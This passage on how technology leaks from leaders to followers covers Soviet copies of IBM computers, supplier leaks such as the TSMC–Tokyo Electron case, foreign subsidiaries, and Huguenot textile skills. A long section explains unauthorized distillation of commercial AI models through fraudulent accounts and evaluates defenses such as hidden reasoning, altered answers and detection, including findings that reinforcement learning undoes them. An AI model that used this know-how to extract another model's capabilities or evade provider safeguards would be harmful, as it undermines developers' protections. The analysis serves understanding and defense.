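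That last figure gives a rough value for Krugman's transfer rate, the share of exclusive goods that followers copy each year. If the chance of imitation were constant, 60 percent in four years would mean a transfer rate of about 0.23, and a product would stay exclusive for 4.4 years on average. If the number of products grew by 5 percent a year, fewer than a fifth would be exclusive to the leader at any time. This estimate of the transfer rate is probably too high for the average product, because rivals have the most reason to copy successful ones. It is also based on American firms imitating one another, which may be easier than imitating a firm abroad.

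Mansfield adds that firms and countries that spend heavily on research tend to adopt others' technology faster. Research helps them judge what a rival has done and respond to it. In the catch-up model *r* and *c* are separate numbers, but this finding implies that they rise together. A follower that responds to isolation by doing more research of its own may also get better at copying whatever still leaks.

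### Soviet copies of American chips and computers

Soviet engineers began copying American integrated circuits almost as soon as the chips existed. The first targets were six chips that Texas Instruments put into mass production in 1962, according to CPU Shack (2025), a website on the history of processors. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union and its East European allies had decided to model their main family of computers, Ryad, on IBM's System/360. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM machines and describes it as backward by the Western and Japanese standards of the time.

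The Soviet Union expected to save time and money by building computers compatible with IBM's, because IBM's design had already succeeded and a large stock of programs existed for it. But a CIA memorandum, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, put the project at least three years behind schedule.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that Ryad's designers used almost every method, legal and illegal, to collect information on IBM's computers. IBM's technical documents, both published and proprietary, helped them more than its machines did. The Soviet Union had also legally bought some IBM computers, which entitled it to take part in SHARE, a user group that exchanged programs and advice. A company that sells complicated equipment has to explain to customers how to use it, and those explanations can be more useful to a copier than the equipment.

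Production was the first obstacle to copying chips. When Soviet engineers tried to reproduce a family of Texas Instruments chips, their early circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. Later versions had an extra transistor, which the Soviet makers needed to reach the same speed. American makers reached it by adding gold to precisely the right places on the chip. The CIA inferred from the Soviet circuit that Soviet fabrication technology was five to seven years behind.

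This weakness also affected the software. A computer's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, depends closely on the timing of the components. The Soviet components ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microcode was practically useless and the copiers had to write their own. They could reuse much more of IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage the computer as a whole. Even so, Western experts judged that duplicating the operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them, which in Mansfield's terms is a ratio of imitation time to innovation time of about 1.

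Publications could also mislead a copier. Western technical literature had praised circuit boards with many layers of wiring, and the designers of one large Soviet model, the ES-1050, used boards with 12 layers. American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components, because each added layer meant more defective boards. The CIA thought the Soviet designers might not have noticed that American engineers had lost their enthusiasm for boards with many layers. Some ES-1050 computers barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

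East German engineers did better than their Soviet counterparts with the same IBM design. Their ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model, while Hungarian users failed to get an IBM program to run on a smaller Soviet model. The CIA attributed the better East German results to experience with high-quality manufacturing and access to Western technology, particularly through West Germany. East Germany and the Soviet Union were copying the same machines within the same project, so the difference had more to do with the ability to make good parts than with access to the original.

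The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measures the delay from the first delivery of each American product to the first delivery of its Soviet equivalent.

| Technology | Soviet delay |
| --- | --- |
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (the Ryad computers) | 7 to 8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

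For most users the mainframe gap was about four years longer than the table suggests, because the Soviet Union made fewer machines, of lower quality and with less performance for their cost. Factories in the non-Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output also deprived Soviet manufacturers of production experience that they couldn't get by examining a foreign chip. American manufacturers attributed much of their success in raising the share of working chips to high volume, which quickly exposed the steps that were causing defects.

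The first two generations of Ryad computers each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM originals. Copying thus kept the Soviet Union moving at about IBM's pace but didn't close the gap. In a fast-moving field, a constant delay is a large and growing disadvantage. If computers doubled in performance every two years, a delay of eight years would leave the follower with machines one-sixteenth as powerful. The Soviet Union could tolerate its three-year delay in copying the B-29 much more easily.

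Copying was not the only cause of the gap. The CIA also listed rigid central planning, factories that pursued production quotas at the expense of quality, and managers with little reason to take risks. Soviet secrecy contributed too, because officials restricted the sharing of technical information so strictly, especially if it had military uses, that groups unknowingly repeated one another's work. It is also unclear whether the country would have done better without IBM's designs. In 1980 the CIA thought copying had removed many of the risks and in some cases saved time and labor, but had also committed the Soviet Union to following whatever direction IBM took next.

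### What suppliers learn, and where they take it

A leader that orders new machinery has to tell the toolmaker what the tool must do, on which material and how precisely, so the toolmaker learns something about the leader's next process before any product reaches the market. The toolmaker has good reason to find out more, because it will win more orders if its tools suit the process, and it usually sells to the leader's competitors as well.

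TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures many advanced AI chips. One of its engineers left to run equipment sales at the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking tools. In a recent criminal case in Taiwan, the court found that the engineer had obtained secret information about advanced chips from 2023 to 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026). WOKV reported that, in the judge's view, the engineer had exploited relationships with former TSMC colleagues to collect the material, and had photographed and copied it.

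Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC, The Standard reported. In April 2026 the court sentenced the engineer to 10 years in prison and three other former TSMC employees to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's unit 150 million Taiwan dollars, about $5 million. Tokyo Electron maintained that no confidential data had leaked (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*). The unit still decided not to appeal, as *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling* (Lee, 2026) reported in May.

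The case is good evidence that a supplier can gain a lot from knowing a customer's process, but weaker evidence that suppliers pass such knowledge to the customer's rivals, because prosecutors described the motive as selling more to TSMC itself. The leak also came through a former TSMC employee with friends inside the company, so it is partly a case of leakage through hiring. Tokyo Electron had a lot to lose. Fortune (2025) described TSMC as one of its most important customers, and Tokyo Electron's shares were still down more than 4 percent at the end of the week the case became public. The threat of losing TSMC's orders is probably a stronger deterrent than a $5 million fine, but it works only for a buyer as large as TSMC.

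Equipment makers can also spread a process legally, by selling the machines that carry it out. A buyer of the machines gets part of the process, which is the hardest thing to recover by reverse engineering a product. This helps explain why Britain once banned the export of machines while still selling the goods they made. A supplier can even sell a turnkey plant, a complete factory that is ready to run.

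The CIA's 1985 assessment describes one such plant, which the Soviet Union bought from a Japanese firm in the 1970s to make plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory. The contract included enough documentation for the Soviet Union to build duplicate plants. The firm handed over the factory, in Yerevan, in December 1976. It was designed to produce 120 million bits a year, more than the firm's own plants in Japan, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period.

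According to the CIA's information, the problem was the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. As with the aluminum for the Tu-4, the copied design depended on materials from another industry. The seller gave up little of its lead, since it stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant. A leader can often sell old production technology without much danger if it is already moving to something better.

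Even so, the CIA expected that turnkey plants or detailed production know-how would let the Soviet Union narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. A follower with better materials and more experienced engineers could have gained far more from the Yerevan plant. The buyer's other industries therefore matter as much as the machinery when a leader decides whether to sell it or to ask its suppliers not to.

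### Producing in another country

A company that exports finished goods keeps its factory at home. If it builds a factory abroad instead, local workers and managers learn the process by running it, and local contractors learn what the factory needs from them. Economists once expected firms to introduce a product at home, then export it, and build foreign plants only when the technology was mature.

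By the 1970s American firms were sending new technology abroad much sooner. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports how 23 firms expected to exploit new technologies abroad in the first five years after launch. The main channel was expected to be a foreign subsidiary for 74 percent of the projects, exports for 15 percent, licensing for 9 percent and joint ventures for 2 percent. Firms often started making a new product overseas within a year of introducing it in the United States. About 75 percent of the technologies that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, up from about 27 percent earlier in the 1960s.

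Firms were much more cautious with processes, as the plans of the seven large chemical companies in the sample make clear.

| Type of research project | Mainly through foreign subsidiaries | Mainly through exports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely new product | 72 percent | 4 percent |
| Improvement to a product | 69 percent | 9 percent |
| Improvement to a process | 45 percent | 53 percent |
| Entirely new process | 17 percent | 83 percent |

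The companies were willing to make new products abroad almost at once, but they preferred to keep new processes at home and export the resulting goods. They told Mansfield that process technology was harder to control once it had gone abroad, because they could seldom tell whether a foreign firm was illegally using it. A copied process is hidden inside the other firm's factory, where it can't be inspected like a product on sale. These are the plans of seven firms in one industry in 1974, so the size of the difference matters more than the exact percentages. The firms took a middle course between openness and isolation, trading freely but keeping only their newest methods at home.

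Joint ventures are riskier for the leader than wholly owned subsidiaries. The local partner helps to run the business, so its managers can learn the process, and it may later compete with the leader. That may be one reason the firms in Mansfield's sample planned so few joint ventures. If a government requires one for entry to its market, as China did for foreign carmakers, the leader has to decide whether the sales are worth more than what its partner will learn. Refusing is harder when a rival might accept the terms, because the rival would then get the market and might teach the partner much the same things.

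Host countries gain from foreign production. Mansfield and a colleague estimated that output outside the United States would have been at least $35 billion a year, or 1 percent, lower if American multinationals had not transferred technology in this way. The estimate is based on limited data, and it doesn't measure leakage, because much of the extra output came from technology that the American owners had chosen to move and were earning money from.

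Knowledge flows back to the leader as well. Mansfield studied 29 overseas laboratories of American firms and found that more than 40 percent of their research spending in 1979 led to technology that the firms then used in the United States. The share varied greatly, and it was higher in laboratories that mainly developed technology for worldwide use than in those that mainly adapted American products to local markets. A leader that closed its foreign operations to prevent leaks would also lose these ideas, and its own growth rate, *g*, would fall.

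### Which products reveal their design

Secrecy can do little to protect a drug once it is on sale, because drugs are among the easiest products to copy. Mansfield notes that without patents, an imitator could often have worked out a new drug's composition and begun making it quickly and fairly cheaply. Patents therefore raised the cost of imitating drugs by a median of about 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Firms said they would not have introduced about half of the patented innovations in the 1981 study without patent protection, and most of those were drugs.

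Aircraft and other machines also reveal their design to anyone who can take them apart, but reproducing them requires a whole industry. A leader can sell them at much less risk to a country without that industry. The risk rises if the buyer is willing to spend what the Soviet Union spent on the Tu-4, or if it has already learned to make the hardest parts under license.

An expert can recover a chip's circuit, as Soviet engineers did, but the circuit does not contain the temperatures, materials and many small corrections that a factory needs to produce working chips in quantity. A customer that buys an AI chip can likewise study its layout without learning how TSMC made it. Some electronics firms have tried to hide even the layout by sealing their products in epoxy resin.

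Goods reveal least when their value comes from a process that leaves little trace in the product. Two of the unpatented products in the 1981 study were of this kind. Their makers had kept the essential information secret, and believed that a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster by forcing them to disclose it. A buyer of such a product learns what it can do and that it can be made. This helps a rival, as in Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal, by showing which line of research is worth funding, but the rival still has to do most of that research itself.

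## Distillation: copying an AI model from its answers

People who use an AI model over the internet receive only its answers, so they can't inspect the model itself. But each answer is a worked example of how to do a task, and a rival can train its own model on millions of them. In this process, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student.

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of GPT and Claude, both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. As with the information in Arrow's account, the buyer pays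 for an answer once but can use it repeatedly. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters that this reuse was the attraction for developers short of computing power.

### From prompts to a trained student

The Reuters review includes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model.

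Larger projects follow much the same steps. The developer writes prompts that call for a skill the student lacks, such as repairing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher. The developer then filters the answers, for instance by running the code and discarding whatever fails. Finally, the developer trains the student to give a higher probability to each successive word of the remaining answers. The teacher can also generate practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

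The term comes from a 2015 method by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which needs more information from the teacher. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next word a probability. If a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is," the teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Training reduces

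−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible word. A customer sees only the word that the teacher chose, *w*\*, so training on answers reduces −log *q*(*w*\*) instead. The student learns "Canberra" but not that Sydney was the likeliest mistake.

If the developer sampled the teacher's next word at the same point many times, the average of −log *q*(*w*\*) would approach the full sum. The complete probabilities therefore provide at once what would otherwise take a great many answers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't reveal enough for the 2015 method. He prefers to call today's practice "training on synthetic data", meaning data that a model has written.

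### What the student doesn't get

The student has its own weights, not the teacher's, and may be much smaller and have a different design. The answers also don't reveal how the teacher was trained, so a rival can imitate the current model without learning how to build the next one. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers had a similar problem. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

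Skills that come from reinforcement learning are also hard to copy completely. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker grades the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, because the aim is to improve what the student does. Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the computation. A follower can't avoid that computation by buying answers from a teacher.

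A student model can use a teacher's answers to get started with reinforcement learning, which has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6 percent chance of at least one success in a batch of 64. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance is 96 percent.

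*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with a controlled comparison of small open models trained on math problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation did more to increase the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its success on the first attempt. The paper tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far smaller than leading commercial models.

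A laboratory that is behind can also train a reasoning model without a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model became famous in January 2025, also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. This was less efficient, but it worked. A laboratory can also pay experts to write out solutions, as Western developers do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has plenty of such experts. Distillation is attractive largely because a model's answers are cheaper and quicker to get than an expert's.

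### The reported scale

The most detailed figures on unauthorized distillation come from Anthropic, one of the companies that say they are victims. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators it linked to Alibaba of having more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

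| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic | Skills Anthropic says it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools |
| Alibaba (linked operators) | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, carrying out long tasks |

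Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check this. SCSP, an American think tank, wants stronger protection for US models, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls on AI chips. It argued in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for these controls, partly because distilling at this scale takes advanced chips.

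Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar accusation from the White House "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. By September, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since the previous December. They included the electronics company Xiaomi, according to ThePrint.

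In its February disclosure, Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In Mansfield's study, American firms generally took about a year to get detailed information on a rival's new product. With distillation, a follower can start collecting a new model's answers on launch day, though it still has to use them to train a better model.

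The US government made its own accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named the four companies in the table and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

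The advisory doesn't show how the agencies reached these conclusions. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but both came out months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. An embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

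The documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence that the practice is common, because Chinese researchers wrote many of them about their own work. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that solve programming problems together. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, particularly in manufacturing, but doesn't tell companies to distill American models.

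These papers can't confirm Anthropic's figures. The Shanghai example used thousands of answers, while the accusations involve millions of exchanges. When US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who knew about the talks.

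### How much the answers are worth

Lambert used the February figures to estimate roughly how much training data was collected. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks this could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used a set of worked examples with 20 billion tokens. Exchanges of the same length would give the Alibaba-linked operators another 290 to 720 billion tokens, but Anthropic hasn't published the length of the exchanges.

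DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model and suspected that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. He also doubts that the amount of data is a good guide to its usefulness. Researchers have often found that training a student model on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes the student worse, and finding out which answers help takes research.

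Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could use distillation to keep up. It estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and it calls this estimate weak. If "several-fold" means three to five times, the laboratory would perform as though it had 30 to 50 percent of its rivals' computing power.

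Some of the evidence comes from R1, which DeepSeek distilled into several smaller Qwen models. In the table, AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, MATH is a set of generally easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to produce each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
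| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How closely a student appears to match R1 depends on the test. The smallest student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of its score on AIME. The students also needed less computing power for their initial training than models usually need to reach the same scores, by an estimated several-fold on GPQA and orders of magnitude on MATH.

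Broader comparisons are less dramatic. Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth as much data as the best open models of its size and outperformed them on several tests. But distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from originals that are probably several times larger. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

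Controlled studies from 2026 likewise found large gains on some tasks and small ones on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from three commercial models. On grade-school math problems, the model initially scored below 1 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3 percent, while training on the commercial models' written reasoning raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH problems, training on final answers alone raised the score to 11 percent, and training on the reasoning raised it to between 12 and 16 percent. The near-zero starting scores suggest that some of the improvement came from learning how to set out a solution.

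A student can match a leading model if the task is narrow enough. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), models predicted which parts of a document would hold readers' attention. The teacher combined the scores of five leading models on 10,000 documents. A student with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the best single leading model, though slightly worse than the five combined. Tripling the number of documents had barely helped a simpler student, so the improvement came from using a larger one. As with the East German computer makers, the result depended heavily on the copier's existing ability.

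### Main cause or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The advisory describes it as the core of the six companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

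Settling this would require knowing how fast Chinese laboratories would have progressed without answers from American models. Test scores can't show that, as SCSP acknowledges, because they combine a laboratory's own advances with whatever it copied. The timing also fits the official's claim rather badly. In the figures SCSP uses, the gap was narrowest in January 2025 and had widened by that November, while the largest reported campaign took place in spring 2026. But earlier distillation may have gone unreported. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

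Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese models' training. He thinks it matters most when a laboratory has no training process of its own for a skill, because a batch of good examples can produce a large improvement. The advantage fades as more models acquire the skill and the laboratory has more models to learn from. He expected distillation to matter less overall as training relied more on reinforcement learning, which he considers Chinese laboratories excellent at. Epoch AI concludes that computing power matters most.

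Distillation probably speeds up Chinese laboratories' progress appreciably, but no one has shown that it is the main cause of that progress. Part of its appeal may be, as Lambert points out, that a laboratory that has money but can't buy enough processors can pay an American company to do some of the computing for it. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computing, and Olmo 3's developers used millions of hours of processor time for it.

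In the catch-up model, the disagreement is about how much of the follower's growth comes from distillation. If that share were 60 percent, a leader would gain from defenses that stopped half of the distillation, as long as they slowed its own growth by less than 30 percent. If the share were 20 percent, the limit would be 10 percent. Both shares are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that the follower doesn't respond by doing more research of its own.

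Losing access might hurt a follower that had neglected its own research more than the static numbers show. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued similarly in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the follower would keep the models it had already trained, so the harm would appear only gradually, as it fell behind on later ones.

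### Hiding or altering the answers

The simplest defense is to show users less of what the model writes. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and that working makes especially good training material. OpenAI does not show the full text, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now return a summary of the reasoning with the complete answer. This makes it harder for customers to see where the model went wrong and takes away material that outside researchers had been studying.

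Summaries offer some protection. Students in *The Distillation Game* learned something from them, but less than from full reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that most of this protection disappeared when students were also trained with reinforcement learning. After that training, students that had started from what any customer can see were about as good at math as those that had started from the full hidden reasoning. The study worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, neither of which was its developer's best model.

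A developer can also defend against distillation by altering the model's answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defenses with one pair of Qwen models, measuring what the student learned and how much worse the teacher became for ordinary customers. The table gives the mathematics results for four of these defenses.

| Defense | Student's score after distillation | Loss in the teacher's own score |
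| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | None |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8 percent |
| Wrong answers to 30 percent of prompts | 66.6% | 24 percent |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 13 percent |
| Final answer only, with no working | 31.4% | 84 percent |

Three of these defenses harmed customers but barely affected the student. Removing all the worked steps from answers more than halved the student's score, but it made the service nearly useless for anyone with a math question. It gave no protection for programming, perhaps because the code itself shows how to solve the problem. Hiding a model's private reasoning is much less drastic and protects less, because a commercial model can still explain its answer to the customer.

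Rewording fails because it keeps the meaning, which the customer pays for and the student learns from. More targeted changes can work better. The defense in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) first produces good reasoning, then rewrites it so that students learn less from it. This lowered the scores of two students that were already fairly capable. Telling the teacher to write misleading reasoning in one step barely worked, leaving student accuracy within 3 percent of normal.

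That success may not last if the student is trained further. Javaheri and colleagues say that all earlier work known to them tested defenses immediately after distillation. They tested another well-known method, which adjusts the teacher's choice of words to spoil the student's training, and then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. At the mild settings, this almost eliminated the damage to the student. Even the mildest setting reduced the teacher's own performance by 10 percent, probably more than a company could accept in a product it sells. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but only because it had made the teacher very bad as well.

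### Detecting distillers and checking customers

Altering answers would harm honest customers less if the developer could do it only to distillers. The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that when the suspicion is wrong, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing.

A detector could easily flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose 1,000 accounts out of a million are distilling, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. The developer could reduce the errors by looking for more evidence before acting, but the distillers would go on collecting answers in the meantime.

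Detection is difficult because a single prompt usually looks innocent. A mathematician who wants the steps of a proof and a rival who wants to train a model on them may send exactly the same request. Distillation shows up in patterns across many requests, such as thousands of similar prompts about one valuable skill from accounts that act together. Anthropic has built systems that look for these patterns. According to Javaheri and colleagues, published reports suggest that such systems have mostly found campaigns in hindsight, and real-time detection is a promising but unsolved problem. The agencies recommend watching for heavy use by a new account, among other signs, but a legitimate business with a large first job would show it too.

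Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says people exploited most often. Those programs exist to make access easy, so students, researchers and young companies bear much of the inconvenience. Anthropic also gives up sales by not offering Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, on national security grounds. It alleges that the distillation campaigns took place despite this restriction.

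Refusing requests in a single sensitive field is easier to justify. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions. Javaheri and colleagues recount how these reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve a model's hacking abilities. People with legitimate security questions lose some help, but everyone else keeps the full service. A company couldn't do the same for programming or mathematics without turning away many of its best customers.

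Developers can also share what they detect, since a campaign may be spread thinly across several services. Anthropic has asked the US government to clarify how far antitrust law allows competitors to share this information, and it wants penalties for companies that distill without permission. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that, as of June, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. Two senators were planning an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to be improperly accessing the output of American models.

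Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while the best models are on sale to outside developers, and that restricting chips would do far more. A company could instead offer its strongest model only through its own products, or only to selected customers. Just after the February disclosure, Lambert wrote that he did not expect any leading laboratory to risk withdrawing general access soon.

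## Hired staff, emigrants and spies

A company could end distillation of its best model by no longer selling access to it, but the people who built the model could still leave for a rival. They would take with them a lot of unwritten knowledge that customers never see.

### What people carry

Some of what people take with them is tacit skill, such as the Russian physicists' way of measuring sapphire. Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, points out that even a fully documented technique needs interpretation, so an instructor must pass some tacit knowledge to the new user.

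People also know what failed, which products and publications mostly don't show. Suppose a method has ten plausible versions and only one works. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average. If a new employee knows that six of them fail, the average drops to 2.5. This knowledge may be especially valuable in AI because, according to Epoch AI, laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

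Experienced people can also judge what to try next. When a plan goes wrong, someone who helped write it can make new decisions that a stolen copy doesn't contain. In the catch-up model, someone who changes sides therefore raises both the follower's own rate of innovation, *r*, and the speed at which it learns from the leader, *c*.

Recruits bring a laboratory what they learned elsewhere, but many of them later leave and take its knowledge with them. If a tenth of its researchers leave each year, a laboratory that grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 will go from losing 100 a year to losing 200. A leader probably loses more with each leaver than it gains with each recruit, because its staff know more that others don't. But recruits from several rivals bring different ideas, which a leader that trained all its own staff would have to discover for itself.

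### Huguenot textile makers in Prussia

Before the Industrial Revolution, techniques spread mainly when skilled people moved, and rarely through publications or blueprints. Early migrations therefore show more clearly than modern ones what knowledge people take with them.

In October 1685, Louis XIV made Protestantism illegal in France. About 200,000 French Protestants, or Huguenots, fled, though those caught risked life imprisonment, slavery or death. Between 16,000 and 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a country of about 1.5 million people that was well behind France in manufacturing. They brought the knitting loom for stockings, a secret method of dyeing and the art of printing on cotton. The Prussian ruler, Frederick William, lent them money to set up large workshops, and some of their contracts required them to teach local apprentices.

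In the short run, the Huguenots' arrival did not close the technological gap between Germany and France. Many of the manufactories closed soon after their subsidies ran out, because there was little demand for their luxury goods. The Huguenots also lived in separate communities with their own churches, and some locals refused to buy from them.

To look for a longer-run effect, Hornung combined lists of Huguenot settlers from 1700 with a Prussian survey of 750 textile manufactories in 1802. Among manufactories with the same number of workers and looms and the same value of materials, output was about 1.5 percent higher for every additional percentage point of Huguenots in the town's population a century earlier. Huguenots made up an average of 5.8 percent of the population in towns that took them in, which would mean about 9 percent more output.

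The Huguenots may simply have settled in towns that were going to prosper anyway. To test this, Hornung used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) to predict where they settled, since Prussian officials steered many of them to places that had lost people to war and plague. The resulting estimates are similar to or larger than the original ones, but in most versions of the test, the losses predict settlement too weakly for the results to be reliable.

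A comparison with other industries is more convincing. If the Huguenots had just gone to promising towns, those towns should also have done better at making leather, metal goods and tobacco. Hornung found no significant effect across 694 manufactories outside textiles, although makers of soap, which was used to wash wool, did benefit.

The knowledge had outlasted the businesses that brought it, but after a hundred years it still had not spread evenly. Textile manufactories were less productive the farther they were from the nearest Huguenot community. A leader that loses skilled people to a backward rival may therefore have decades before the rival can make full use of their skills.

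### German chemists in the United States

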